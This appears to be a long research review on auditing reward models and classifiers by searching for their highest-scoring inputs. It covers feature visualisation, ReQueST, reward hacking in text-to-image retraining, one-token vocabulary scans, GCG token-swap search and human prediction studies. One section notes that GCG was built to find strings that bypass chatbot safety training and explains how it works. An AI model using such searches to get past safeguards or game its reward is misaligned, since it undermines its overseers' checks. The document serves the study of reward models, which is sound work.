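The vector gᵢ summarises which of the network's channels are active together in image i, which roughly describes the image's textures. The cosine is 1 when two of these vectors point the same way, and μ sets how strongly the search pushes them apart.

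For one unit, an ordinary search produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the search included the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. The real images that activated it supported this. One showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. For another unit, the diverse search produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars, a range that no single picture would have shown.

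The diversity term also sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ, and it can separate images in ways a person wouldn't choose. Real examples vary more naturally and include weak responses as well as strong ones.

### What optima showed that photographs could not

*Feature Visualization* pairs real images with optimised ones for four units in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. Each caption is a question about what the unit detects: baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, buildings or sky. A baseball has curved rows of stitching, so photographs of baseballs can't show whether a unit responds to the ball or to the stripes. An optimised image can contain stripes without a ball. Such an image suggests further tests, such as a striped shirt or a ball without stitching, but it doesn't prove that the unit ignores the rest of a baseball.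 Later researchers have questioned how reliable these images are and how much they help people predict a network's behaviour.

In the best-known example, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (*Inceptionism*, 2015) searched for images that one of Google's networks would classify as dumbbells, and the resulting images included muscular arms. They suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, ranking the training photographs by score would not have revealed that the network associated arms with dumbbells, since every photograph of a dumbbell would also have shown an arm.

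The prior that Mordvintsev and colleagues describe favoured only the statistics of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels, so it couldn't have supplied the arm. If an image generator had drawn the pictures, the arm could have come from its training photographs. But the pictures show only that an arm raised the score where the search ended. Measuring how much the classifier depends on the arm would require testing it on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

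### ReQueST: searching for behaviour that a reward model scores highest

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, made this kind of search part of training a reward model. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), deals with rewards for agents that act over time, such as a program driving a simulated car. The input is a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. ReQueST invents a trajectory, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, retrains the reward model on the labels, and repeats. Each invented trajectory solves

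maximise over trajectories τ: J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p is a separate model of which trajectories are realistic. Raising λ makes the trajectory more realistic, and lowering it lets the search pursue J further.

Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. One is the predicted reward, which produces behaviour that the model may be scoring too high. Another is the predicted reward with its sign reversed, which produces behaviour that the model rates as unsafe. The other two are the disagreement between several copies of the reward model and the distance from trajectories the user has already labelled.

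Their clearest example is a small navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations contained neutral states on the way to the goal and good states inside it, which were further up and to the right. When ReQueST searched for the highest predicted reward, the search went past the goal into the upper right corner. The reward model had extrapolated that further up and to the right was better, much as the toy reward extended its slope for length beyond 400 words. No demonstration reached that corner, so ranking the demonstrations couldn't have revealed the mistake. Once the user labelled those states neutral, the reward model stopped making this mistake.

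The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. ReQueST's final reward model recognised every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baseline methods could collect labels only for states that an agent reached in the training environment. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had set up the task to produce this difference. When testing matched training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse. The labels also came from simulated users, a program that knew the true reward.

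The researchers dropped the four kinds of query one at a time. In the navigation task, leaving out the reward-maximising queries did no harm, evidently because other queries covered the same gap in the data. In a car-racing game, dropping the reward-minimising queries hurt performance most, because cars rarely left the road unless the search made them. So the highest-scoring trajectory was not always needed to repair a reward model, but it is still the most direct way for an auditor to see where an agent that maximises the model's reward would go.

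The best value of λ depended on the task. The navigation task needed λ = 0, because realistic trajectories from the training start would not have reached the trap. In a digit-recognition task, an intermediate value worked best, though that experiment used only the uncertainty and novelty queries. In the racing game, strict realism worked best. Even with a large λ, the first trajectories were too incomprehensible for a user to label usefully, so the researchers had to start each trajectory from a real state.

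A follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), replaced the simulated users with people in a three-dimensional object-collecting task. Training the model of the environment took 160 person-hours of safe exploration, and training the reward model took 10 person-hours of feedback. The agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than one trained with a traditional method.

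### Searching image rewards through a generator

Most recent searches for high-scoring images target rewards for text-to-image generators, which turn a written prompt and random noise into a picture. An auditor can keep the generator fixed and adjust the noise, which is activation maximisation with a generator as the prior. The auditor can instead retrain the generator so that all its pictures score higher.

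In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the noise in three image generators to maximise the scores that models gave the images. These models included PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, which learned from people's judgements of generated images, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. The prompts described people in ordinary situations, such as holding a phone. Maximising PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men.

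They also looked for noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for "a doctor", and then maximised each reward starting from that noise. Of the pictures that first showed someone who was not white, 89.2% showed a white person after maximising HPS, 76.1% after maximising ImageReward and 36.2% after maximising CLIP. They measured race by the pictures' CLIP similarity to photographs of people who had reported their own race. HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so errors in the two may be related, but ImageReward comes from a different base model and shows nearly as large a shift.

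Some of this could come from the generators, which tend to produce the same few kinds of people when a prompt leaves race open. The search started from noise chosen to avoid that tendency, so almost any change to the noise might have let it return. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised the rewards instead, pictures of people who were not white mostly continued to show people who were not white, which the generators' tendency alone doesn't explain. HPS and ImageReward also ranked images of white people highest in sets of existing images that differed mainly in race and gender, even with prompts such as "dishonest".

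Xu, however, audited four scorers at the pixel level and concluded that they favour fidelity, not demographic groups. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that scorers trained on human preferences favour attractive faces, while CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor behave differently. A search that changes the whole image can alter race, attractiveness, lighting and sharpness together, so we can't tell from the final image how much each contributed to its score.

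### Retraining the generator

Retraining a generator can push its scores well beyond those of real pictures. In *MEND*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise its scores on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. In 200 updates, the average score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, while the scores from every other evaluator collapsed. Hardly any of the museum images that Taylor and colleagues scored with this predictor reached 6.5. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) found that two older retraining methods easily reach scores near 9, and notes that such scores typically mean the generator has completely lost what it had learned about images before retraining.

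PickScore held up better. After 200 updates it was still rising, and the gains in other evaluators' scores had flattened without reversing. After 100 updates in a larger run, the scores from every other evaluator Saini and colleagues used had also risen, but a measure of image diversity had fallen from 0.58 to 0.20. These evaluators may share PickScore's biases, since several of them were also trained on human preferences. When they retrained on a version of HPS for 200 updates, its score kept rising over the second hundred while the score from a newer version, HPSv3, fell. A second scorer can therefore reveal over-optimisation if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

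The look of high-scoring pictures depends on the generator as well as the reward. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) retrained models that fill in missing parts of images, and found that HPSv2 favoured bright, complex and vivid pictures, whereas PickScore favoured dim, simple ones with few details. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) found that optimising the generator FLUX.1-dev for PickScore tended to add texture details. Two auditors who each saw only one of these results might report opposite preferences for PickScore. The results for HPS are more consistent, since both papers describe added detail and stronger lighting. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the results of optimising rewards like these.

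Some features of the final pictures may not raise the score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) retrained the generator Janus-Pro against four rewards: HPS, an object detector, a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector. HPS led to over-saturated colours, and the detector led to plain scenes with one central object. All four rewards led to structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

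To test whether image rewards favour such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made for the same prompt, with errors in one picture and none in the other. HPS scored the error-free picture higher in 108 pairs, about half. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. These rewards seem mostly unaffected by the errors, so retraining can introduce errors as a side effect and the score does not correct them. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scored the error-free picture higher in only 84 pairs, which suggests that it slightly favours flawed pictures, although the pictures in a pair could also differ in other ways.

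Hong and colleagues then used about 200 example images to build an extra reward that penalises visible errors. Adding it to HPS during retraining raised GPT-4o's rating of the pictures' realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered their aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55.

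## Searching for the text a reward model scores highest

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing between "love" and "hope", so a search can't adjust a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a search could climb the gradient there as it does with pixels. But the best embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token, and Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that the nearest real token can produce a low value.

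Scoring every possible text is practical only for the shortest ones. At 1,000 answers a second, a computer could score every one-token answer from Gemma's 256,000-token vocabulary in about four minutes. All two-token answers would take two years, and all three-token answers more than 500,000 years. For answers longer than one token, an auditor therefore needs a search that skips most of the possibilities and may miss the best one.

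### Scoring every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. The vocabularies contain words in many languages, word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four started from Gemma 2 and six from versions of Llama 3.

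Two of the models came from the same developer. The 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56. Next was "Felicity", closely followed by "sonder" (a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). Its lowest scores, down to −9.63, were for slurs and words about rape and murder. The 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, followed by "LOVE" at 3.25. Its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly code fragments, such as `.assertFalse` at −11.43.

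Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness shaped the bottom of the Gemma list, while training for helpfulness shaped the bottom of the Llama list. But according to their later study, the developer trained both models on the same preference data, so differences in the data can't explain the contrast.

Scoring every token is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring one-token response, but the top responses may not be sensible. One Llama-based reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked the end-of-text control token, which amounts to an empty reply, second and the code fragment `.Nullable` sixth. These results can't be due to a failed search, since the method tries every token.

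### Changing the question, and asking people

The models gave low scores to some words for groups of people. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, lower than every other token except `.assertFalse`. The Gemma model placed "blacks" among its lowest-scoring tokens. An auditor who saw only these rankings might conclude that the models rate these groups as bad.

Reversing the question tests that reading. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative sentiment scored higher, as expected. But several models gave names of ethnic, religious and sexual groups low scores under both questions. If the models treated a group as something bad, its name should have scored higher under the reversed question, so they seem to penalize any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately often in responses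 people reject, but they couldn't check because developers document their training data poorly. Where the data is public, an easy test would be to count how often each word appears in chosen and rejected responses, as one reader did with web addresses in Anthropic's dataset.

"Depends", "impossible" and "sonder" scored well under both questions and code scored badly under both, so neither ranking was simply the other reversed. When the question was positive, the models' scores differed more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. When it asked for the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. Christian and colleagues worry that asking people which response is better, and never which is worse, makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. But choosing the better of two responses also identifies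 the worse one, so any such effect would have to come from how the question directs people's attention.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This held in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Pleasant words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for sentiment. The pattern then held in two, five and eight models, respectively, so sentiment explained most of the effect for "best" but not for "worst". A base language model learns how common words are, and some of that information may remain in the reward model as a preference. Familiar words may also be better answers to a casual question, which controlling for sentiment doesn't rule out.

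Christian and colleagues used EloEverything as a human baseline. On this website, visitors see two things from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The site had 1.8 million comparisons covering about 7,500 items. The researchers asked the reward models for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a model and people and 0.55 between two models. If ties are ignored, a model agreed with people on about 65% of pairs and with another model on about 78%.

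Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, but one scored "Sports bra" highest and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People ranked "Universe" first and "Black people" around 203rd, while the average ranks across the models were 320 and 6,591. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample, they see pictures, and they may take "which do you rank higher?" to be about importance as much as goodness, so the agreement of 0.29 is a weak measure of how well the models learned human preferences. The figure of 0.55 has fewer such problems because the question was the same for every model, and it shows that an auditor can't assume leading reward models will score the same things highest.

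### Different favourites from the same preference data

"Freedom" and "LOVE" came from testing two models on one question. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues tested whether the difference holds across more wordings and models. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The 27 positive versions combine three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "in the world" and "of all time") and three ways of asking for one word. They tested these on a similar set of ten leading models built on Llama or Gemma.

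They also compared how the models ranked words beyond the top answer, using lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad values. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "friends" and "family". On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher group would then beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

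The Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ in emphasis. Four of the six Llama-based models in the 2025 study also gave some form of "love" the highest score. But the ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

The reversal matters because a model might score a word highly for reasons unrelated to value, such as familiarity. Familiarity should raise a word's score for both positive and negative questions, whereas a value should raise it for one and lower it for the other. On a second word list, covering authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, the families differed on all five for positive questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference kept the same direction for negative questions, so those three are weaker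 evidence of a difference in values.

To find where the difference began, the researchers examined the language models that developers build reward models from. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as the reply. The same split appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and also in the pretrained versions, which had not been trained on preference data for chat. Reading the preference data could not have revealed the split, because the developer, and later the researchers, trained matched pairs of reward models from the two families on the same data.

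The researchers trained their own models on a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and on subsets of another, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and rescored its whole vocabulary to see which words rose or fell as the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed. In the Gemma version, "choice" rose and "neighbors" fell, while in the Llama version, "families" rose and "decision" fell. Which dataset they used made little difference to the gap that remained, but more data made it smaller.

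More data doesn't always close the gap, though. Two models that another group trained on over 630,000 pairs still showed a large gap, perhaps because that group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text. When Christian and colleagues used Qwen as a base, its preference for communion was stronger than Gemma's and, if anything, seemed to grow during training. All of their own runs used small models with 2 or 3 billion parameters.

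### Why a raw log-ratio fills up with junk

The researchers also wanted to rank every token by how much one language model favours it over another, without relying on word lists. The solution for the trained language model gives a way to do this. If training against a reward r turns a model with probabilities π₁ into one with probabilities π₂, rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + C(x)

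Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second. For a single prompt, β and C(x) don't affect the order of the tokens, so an auditor can rank them by log q − log p, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give a token.

In practice, the top-ranked tokens are mostly ones that neither model would almost ever write. If the first model gives a code fragment a probability of 10⁻¹² and the second gives it 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is log 10,000, or 9.2. If the first model answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and the second 50%, the log-ratio is only log 5, or 1.6. The code fragment ranks far higher, even though it would appear in at most one in a hundred million answers, and the difference between such small probabilities may be meaningless.

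Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The scrap of code now scores about 0.00000005, and "Freedom" scores 0.48. A token can rank highly only if at least one of the models has a real chance of writing it. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score, which would not be true if the weight were p or q alone.

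To test the measure on a change they had made themselves, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and compared it with the original. On held-out questions, the weighted score put all ten words in its top ten when the conversation format matched the one used in training. Three of the seven alternatives did equally well, but only one of those still matched the weighted score when the format differed, and that one lacked the symmetry.

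The researchers used the weighted score to rank the 85,517 tokens shared by Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. "Freedom" was the token furthest towards the Llama end. The two furthest towards the Gemma end were the double asterisk that opens or closes bold text, followed by "Love". The researchers repeated this for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models. "Freedom" was further towards the Llama end than "Love" every time, and the gap tended to widen with model size. Nobody chose these two words before the ranking, so this is stronger evidence than the word lists that the contrast is among the largest differences between the families, at least in how they answer this question.

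The weighting hides anything rare, including behaviour that an auditor would care about. A token that one model produces once in a million replies and the other never produces will rank below trivial differences in punctuation. The weighting works as a prior on what counts as a difference, and suits questions about typical answers better than a search for hidden triggers.

### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

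Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the usual tool for searching for the highest-scoring answers longer than one token. Researchers developed it to find strings that bypass chatbots' safety training. It starts with any string, such as "x x x", and improves it one token at a time.

The method uses gradients without leaving real text. It represents each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The network can multiply this row by its table of embeddings, which gives the same result as looking the token up, but also gives a gradient for every place in the row. If g(i, v) is the gradient for token v at position i, then replacing token u with token v should change the score by roughly

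g(i, v) − g(i, u)

One backward pass through the network estimates how much each possible token swap would change the score. A three-token answer has about 768,000 possible swaps in Gemma's vocabulary. The estimates are rough because they are linear approximations and a swap is a large change. The search therefore picks some of the most promising swaps at random, computes their real scores, keeps the best and repeats.

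Christian and colleagues adapted GCG to maximise a reward and ran it on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from the 2025 study. The original method tended to cycle through the same strings when answers were very short, so they added changes from a later version. The search never adds or removes tokens, so the answer stays the same length as the starting string.

| Question | Search | Answer | Score |
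|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing, in one word | Every token | `LOVE` | 4.56 |
| Greatest thing, in one word | Token swaps | `** LOVE **` | 9.05 |
| Greatest thing, in one word | Token swaps | `** LIFE.` | 9.45 |
| Worst thing, in one word | Token swaps | `despair **` | 3.40 |
| Worst thing, in one word | Token swaps | `** regret` | 4.56 |

They also dropped "in one word" from the question and searched for longer answers. The search for the best thing ever started from a row of x's and reached a string that begins "Ultimate answer & undervalued", ends "Cheers friend!" and scores 9.68. The equivalent search for the worst thing reached a string that ends "This famous response WINS!" and scores 7.52. Strings of code and symbols scored as low as −17. Each question has its own arbitrary offset, so 9.68 for the longer answer isn't necessarily an improvement on 9.45 for the short one.

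The long answers depended on where the search began. Starting from the sentence "There is no objectively best thing ever", the search reached a different string, about perception and bliss, that scored 9.34. The two strings can't both be the highest-scoring answer, and probably neither is. They share exclamation, praise and asterisks with other strings from the search, and these common features are more informative than the exact wording of either.

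### Does the model like bold text?

`** LOVE **` scores 4.48 points more than `LOVE`, and the scores are comparable because they come from the same reward model and question. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap implies that people would choose the version with asterisks 98.9% of the time. People are unlikely to care that much about asterisks, so either the model greatly exaggerates a real preference or the gain comes from something else.

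Formatting may matter. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold in Markdown, the notation that chatbots commonly use. Asterisks appeared in high-scoring answers to both the positive and the negative question, so they don't raise scores merely by sounding cheerful. The comparison of language models also found that Gemma 2 2B differed most from Llama 3.2 3B in its tendency to open with asterisks. This reward model is built on a Gemma model of that size, so it may have inherited a preference for answers that look like Gemma's.

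Other details fit less well. The printed result has spaces just inside the asterisks, which normally prevent Markdown from making a word bold, though the paper warns that its printed spacing may not be exact. The higher-scoring `** LIFE.` has asterisks on one side only and ends with a full stop. "LIFE" alone scored below 3.86, so adding the asterisks and full stop raised its score by at least 5.6 points and put it ahead of "LOVE". Asterisks alone weren't among the model's top twenty one-token answers. The gain therefore depends on the combination, and part of it may come from having more than one token, or from ending with punctuation as a normal reply does.

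The search can't separate these explanations, because it reports only the winners. An auditor would want the scores of some losing strings: "LOVE" followed by a full stop, "LOVE" in properly formatted bold, and "LOVE" between two meaningless tokens. If the meaningless tokens raise the score nearly as much, most of the effect comes from length. If only the asterisks do, the model responds to formatting in very short answers, and the auditor would still need to test whether bolding a word in an ordinary paragraph also raises the score. I think the evidence so far best fits a mixture, in which the model inherited a tendency to score Gemma's formatting highly and that tendency becomes far stronger than normal on a reply of two or three tokens.

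### Adding a fluency term

Nothing in GCG favours readable text, as *ContextBench* (2025) points out, and most strings of tokens are gibberish. Thompson and colleagues added a term for fluency. They maximised the activity of units inside a language model, but their method works for any score that has a gradient, and with a reward in that place the objective is

maximise over responses y: r(x, y) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

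P is the probability that a language model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. The average of −log P is the text's cross-entropy, which is low when every token is easy to predict. Suppose one answer scores 9 with a cross-entropy of 8 and another scores 6 with a cross-entropy of 4. The second answer wins only if λ, the weight on cross-entropy, is above 0.75.

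Because nobody knows the right λ in advance, Thompson and colleagues' algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, keeps eight texts at once, each the best so far for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each text by gradient-guided swaps and keeps the best variant for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one text and restarts from that one to avoid getting stuck. The final texts range from readable ones with moderate scores to unreadable ones with high scores.

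One test looked for 12-token texts after which the model Pythia-12B would predict the word "dog", without using the word itself. The results show what fluency costs. The measure is how far "dog" leads the next most likely token:

| Text | Perplexity | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 91 | 0.97 |
| "canine not running and shown by 1. >The" | 341 | 3.59 |
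| "canine reading Bh triv" and further symbols | 18,840 | 4.62 |

Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy. For 12-token pieces of Pythia's training text, the average cross-entropy is 3.7, a perplexity of about 40, and two standard deviations above that average is a perplexity of about 365. The second text falls within this normal range and has more than three-quarters of the highest lead, but it isn't fluent. The training text includes code, lists and fragments that start mid-sentence, so a text can pass a statistical test of fluency and still be meaningless to a reader.

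Their most detailed case was a unit that responds to phrases like "for example". The search found combinations such as "ie example" and misspellings such as "exmaple", which would be rare in any dataset. At a cross-entropy of 4, its texts activated the unit 1 to 1.5 points more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of real text. But when the researchers searched along random directions in the model's internal activity and kept only texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than the search. Ranking real examples can therefore be competitive when a fluency term keeps the search close to natural text.

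Individual runs are also unreliable. In 60 runs on the "example" unit from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An auditor who ran the search once and found nothing would have learned little. Thompson and colleagues attribute some of the stuck searches to two-token words, where changing either token alone ruins the word, so the search never changes both. They also warn that the texts that activate a unit most strongly can misrepresent what it usually does. Below an activation of 5, the "example" unit responded to many things unrelated to examples.

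*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that the starting text largely determines whether a search succeeds. Its method first grows texts from single tokens by adding likely next tokens and keeping the best texts, in several groups that never mix. It then swaps tokens, using gradients in about half the rounds and a language model's suggestions in the rest, while gradually increasing the penalty for poor fluency. On features inside Gemma 2 2B, the method consistently beat GCG and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization. None of these experiments used a reward model, so it is still unknown how well the methods would work on one.

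A response's score depends on its prompt, so each prompt needs its own search. At the 200 seconds per run that Thompson and colleagues report, running one search for each of 1,000 prompts would take one graphics processor more than two days. The language model that scores fluency must also use the same tokens as the reward model, so Gemma is the obvious choice for a Gemma-based reward model. But "Love" is already a likely answer under Gemma, so if the search returns "Love", the fluency term may be responsible. Repeating the search with the reward's sign reversed, or with a different reward model that uses the same tokens, would help show whether the result came from the reward or the fluency term.

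### Letting a language model write while the reward chooses

The most readable results come from giving the language model control of the writing. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, build a response from left to right. At each step a language model π proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the search picks the token v with the highest value of

r(x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁v) + α log π(v | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

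A larger α keeps the text closer to what the language model would have written on its own. This search is the most constrained, because it can only use tokens from the k proposals.

They wanted to find responses that the reward model scores wrongly, which requires knowing which responses are bad. They trained a language model on preference data with the labels flipped, so that it writes responses people would reject, and used the reward to steer it towards high scores. To find good responses with low scores, they steered a normally trained language model towards low scores. (The paper's printed formula for this second case adds the fluency term to a quantity it minimises, which would favour unlikely tokens; the stated aim requires subtracting it.) The reward model fails if it scores a bad response above the original good one, or a good response below the original bad one.

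They tested this on reward models trained on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, and used GPT-4 and Gemini to check that the responses really were good or bad. The method found good responses with wrongly low scores more often than making random edits or asking a language model to vary chosen attributes. For bad responses with wrongly high scores, the simpler methods did about as well. The original reward models ranked only 63% and 69% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so some of these failures may be everyday errors that would also turn up in a larger pool of real responses.

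Training on corrected failures made the reward models more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling of harmful text. In the version they published in 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35% to 45%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, by 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points. The improvement in robustness suggests that the search found weaknesses that extend beyond the particular responses it generated. As the researchers acknowledge, the method finds examples of failure but doesn't explain them, so someone still has to read the examples and form hypotheses, as with top-scoring real responses.

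The search also relies on the scores of unfinished responses, which there is good reason to distrust because training normally uses only the score at the final token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models from seven base models and tested them on pairs of responses. The models picked the better response 84% to 94% of the time when given full responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each. Guessing would give 50%.

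The search by Pathmanathan and Huang can still succeed, because the researchers score every finished response and keep only real failures. But the scores of partial responses guide the search poorly, so it misses some failures, and finding few is weak evidence that few exist. Nikulkov's remedy adds a penalty during training when the score of a partial response differs from the score of the whole. In the largest model, this raised accuracy halfway through a response from 60% to 89% without lowering accuracy on full responses. The gain was sometimes modest in the smaller models, and an auditor would have to retrain an existing reward model to use this remedy.

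### How far one-word answers stand for full responses

An auditor can be sure of finding the optimum only among single-token responses, but chatbots seldom answer in one word. Christian and colleagues argue that their findings extend to longer text, because their multi-token searches showed the same patterns. But those searches covered only one model, which was based on Gemma. They show that love, emphatic praise and remarks about subjectivity still score well in longer strings, but they can't show that Llama-based models favour agency in longer answers.

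Some tokens are only parts of words. In the comparison between Llama and Gemma, Llama favoured tokens such as "Un" and "Cur", which are presumably the beginnings of longer words. A language model's probability for "Cur" reflects all the answers that start that way, whereas a reward model scores "Cur" as the complete reply. A word that is a single token in one vocabulary may be two in another, so comparisons between families often use only shared tokens.

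Nikulkov found that standard training doesn't make a reward model's score for an opening predict its score for the whole response. A high score for "Love" as a complete answer is therefore little evidence of how the model would score a paragraph that begins with "Love" or argues for it. A paragraph's accuracy, length and tone also affect its score and may easily outweigh a difference of a point or two between words.

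The inherited preference could also be larger in full responses, where a theme can appear in every sentence. To test this, one could write pairs of paragraphs that answer the same question equally well, one in terms of independence and achievement and the other in terms of relationships. Two reward models trained on identical data, one built from Llama and the other from Gemma, would then score each pair. Their raw scores have different offsets, so the test should compare the score gap between the paragraphs in each model. If the gap differs between the models in the same direction as it did for single words, the one-word result also holds for paragraphs.

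## Which evidence helps people predict a model's scores

After studying top-scoring examples or a synthetic optimum, an auditor usually has an explanation of what the score favours. One way to test that explanation is to use it to predict which of two new inputs the model will score higher. If people who have seen the evidence predict no better than people who haven't, they learned little about the score from it, however convincing it looked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for explaining networks, recommends this test, with new inputs and a comparison group that gets no explanation.

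Researchers have tested people this way mainly with image classifiers, and more often on units inside the classifiers than on class scores. A unit here is a channel, and the researchers use its average activity over the whole image in place of the score.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images strongly activate units of GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly, rated their confidence, and then learned the answer. The references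 were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made with the method in *Feature Visualization*.

Ten people took part in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images as references and 92% with photographs, which had been included as a simple baseline. Photographs also made them more confident and, on trials they got right, about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

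A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images and whether they included weakly activating ones. With one strongly activating reference, participants were 73% accurate when it was a photograph and about 65% accurate when it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, they were 91% accurate with photographs and 72% accurate with synthetic images. Accuracy was higher with photographs in all four arrangements. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because accuracy with the full set of synthetic references was ten percentage points lower than in the first experiment.

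Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked units at random or picked ones whose synthetic images looked especially easy to interpret.

### Covering part of a photograph

If a search adds only what raises the score, as *Feature Visualization* argues, its result should show which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square. In one copy, they put the square where it left the unit's activity lowest, and in the other, where it left the activity highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes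 should do well, while someone who knows only that it responds to photographs of dogs may not.

The study tested 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Each crowdworker saw one kind of reference. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no references. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The mixture brought no clear gain, although people who study networks often look at real and synthetic images together. The two researchers did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low accuracy.

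Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that leaves more of the main object visible is correct 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. The references therefore added only about four points to what a person could score by assuming that networks respond to prominent objects.

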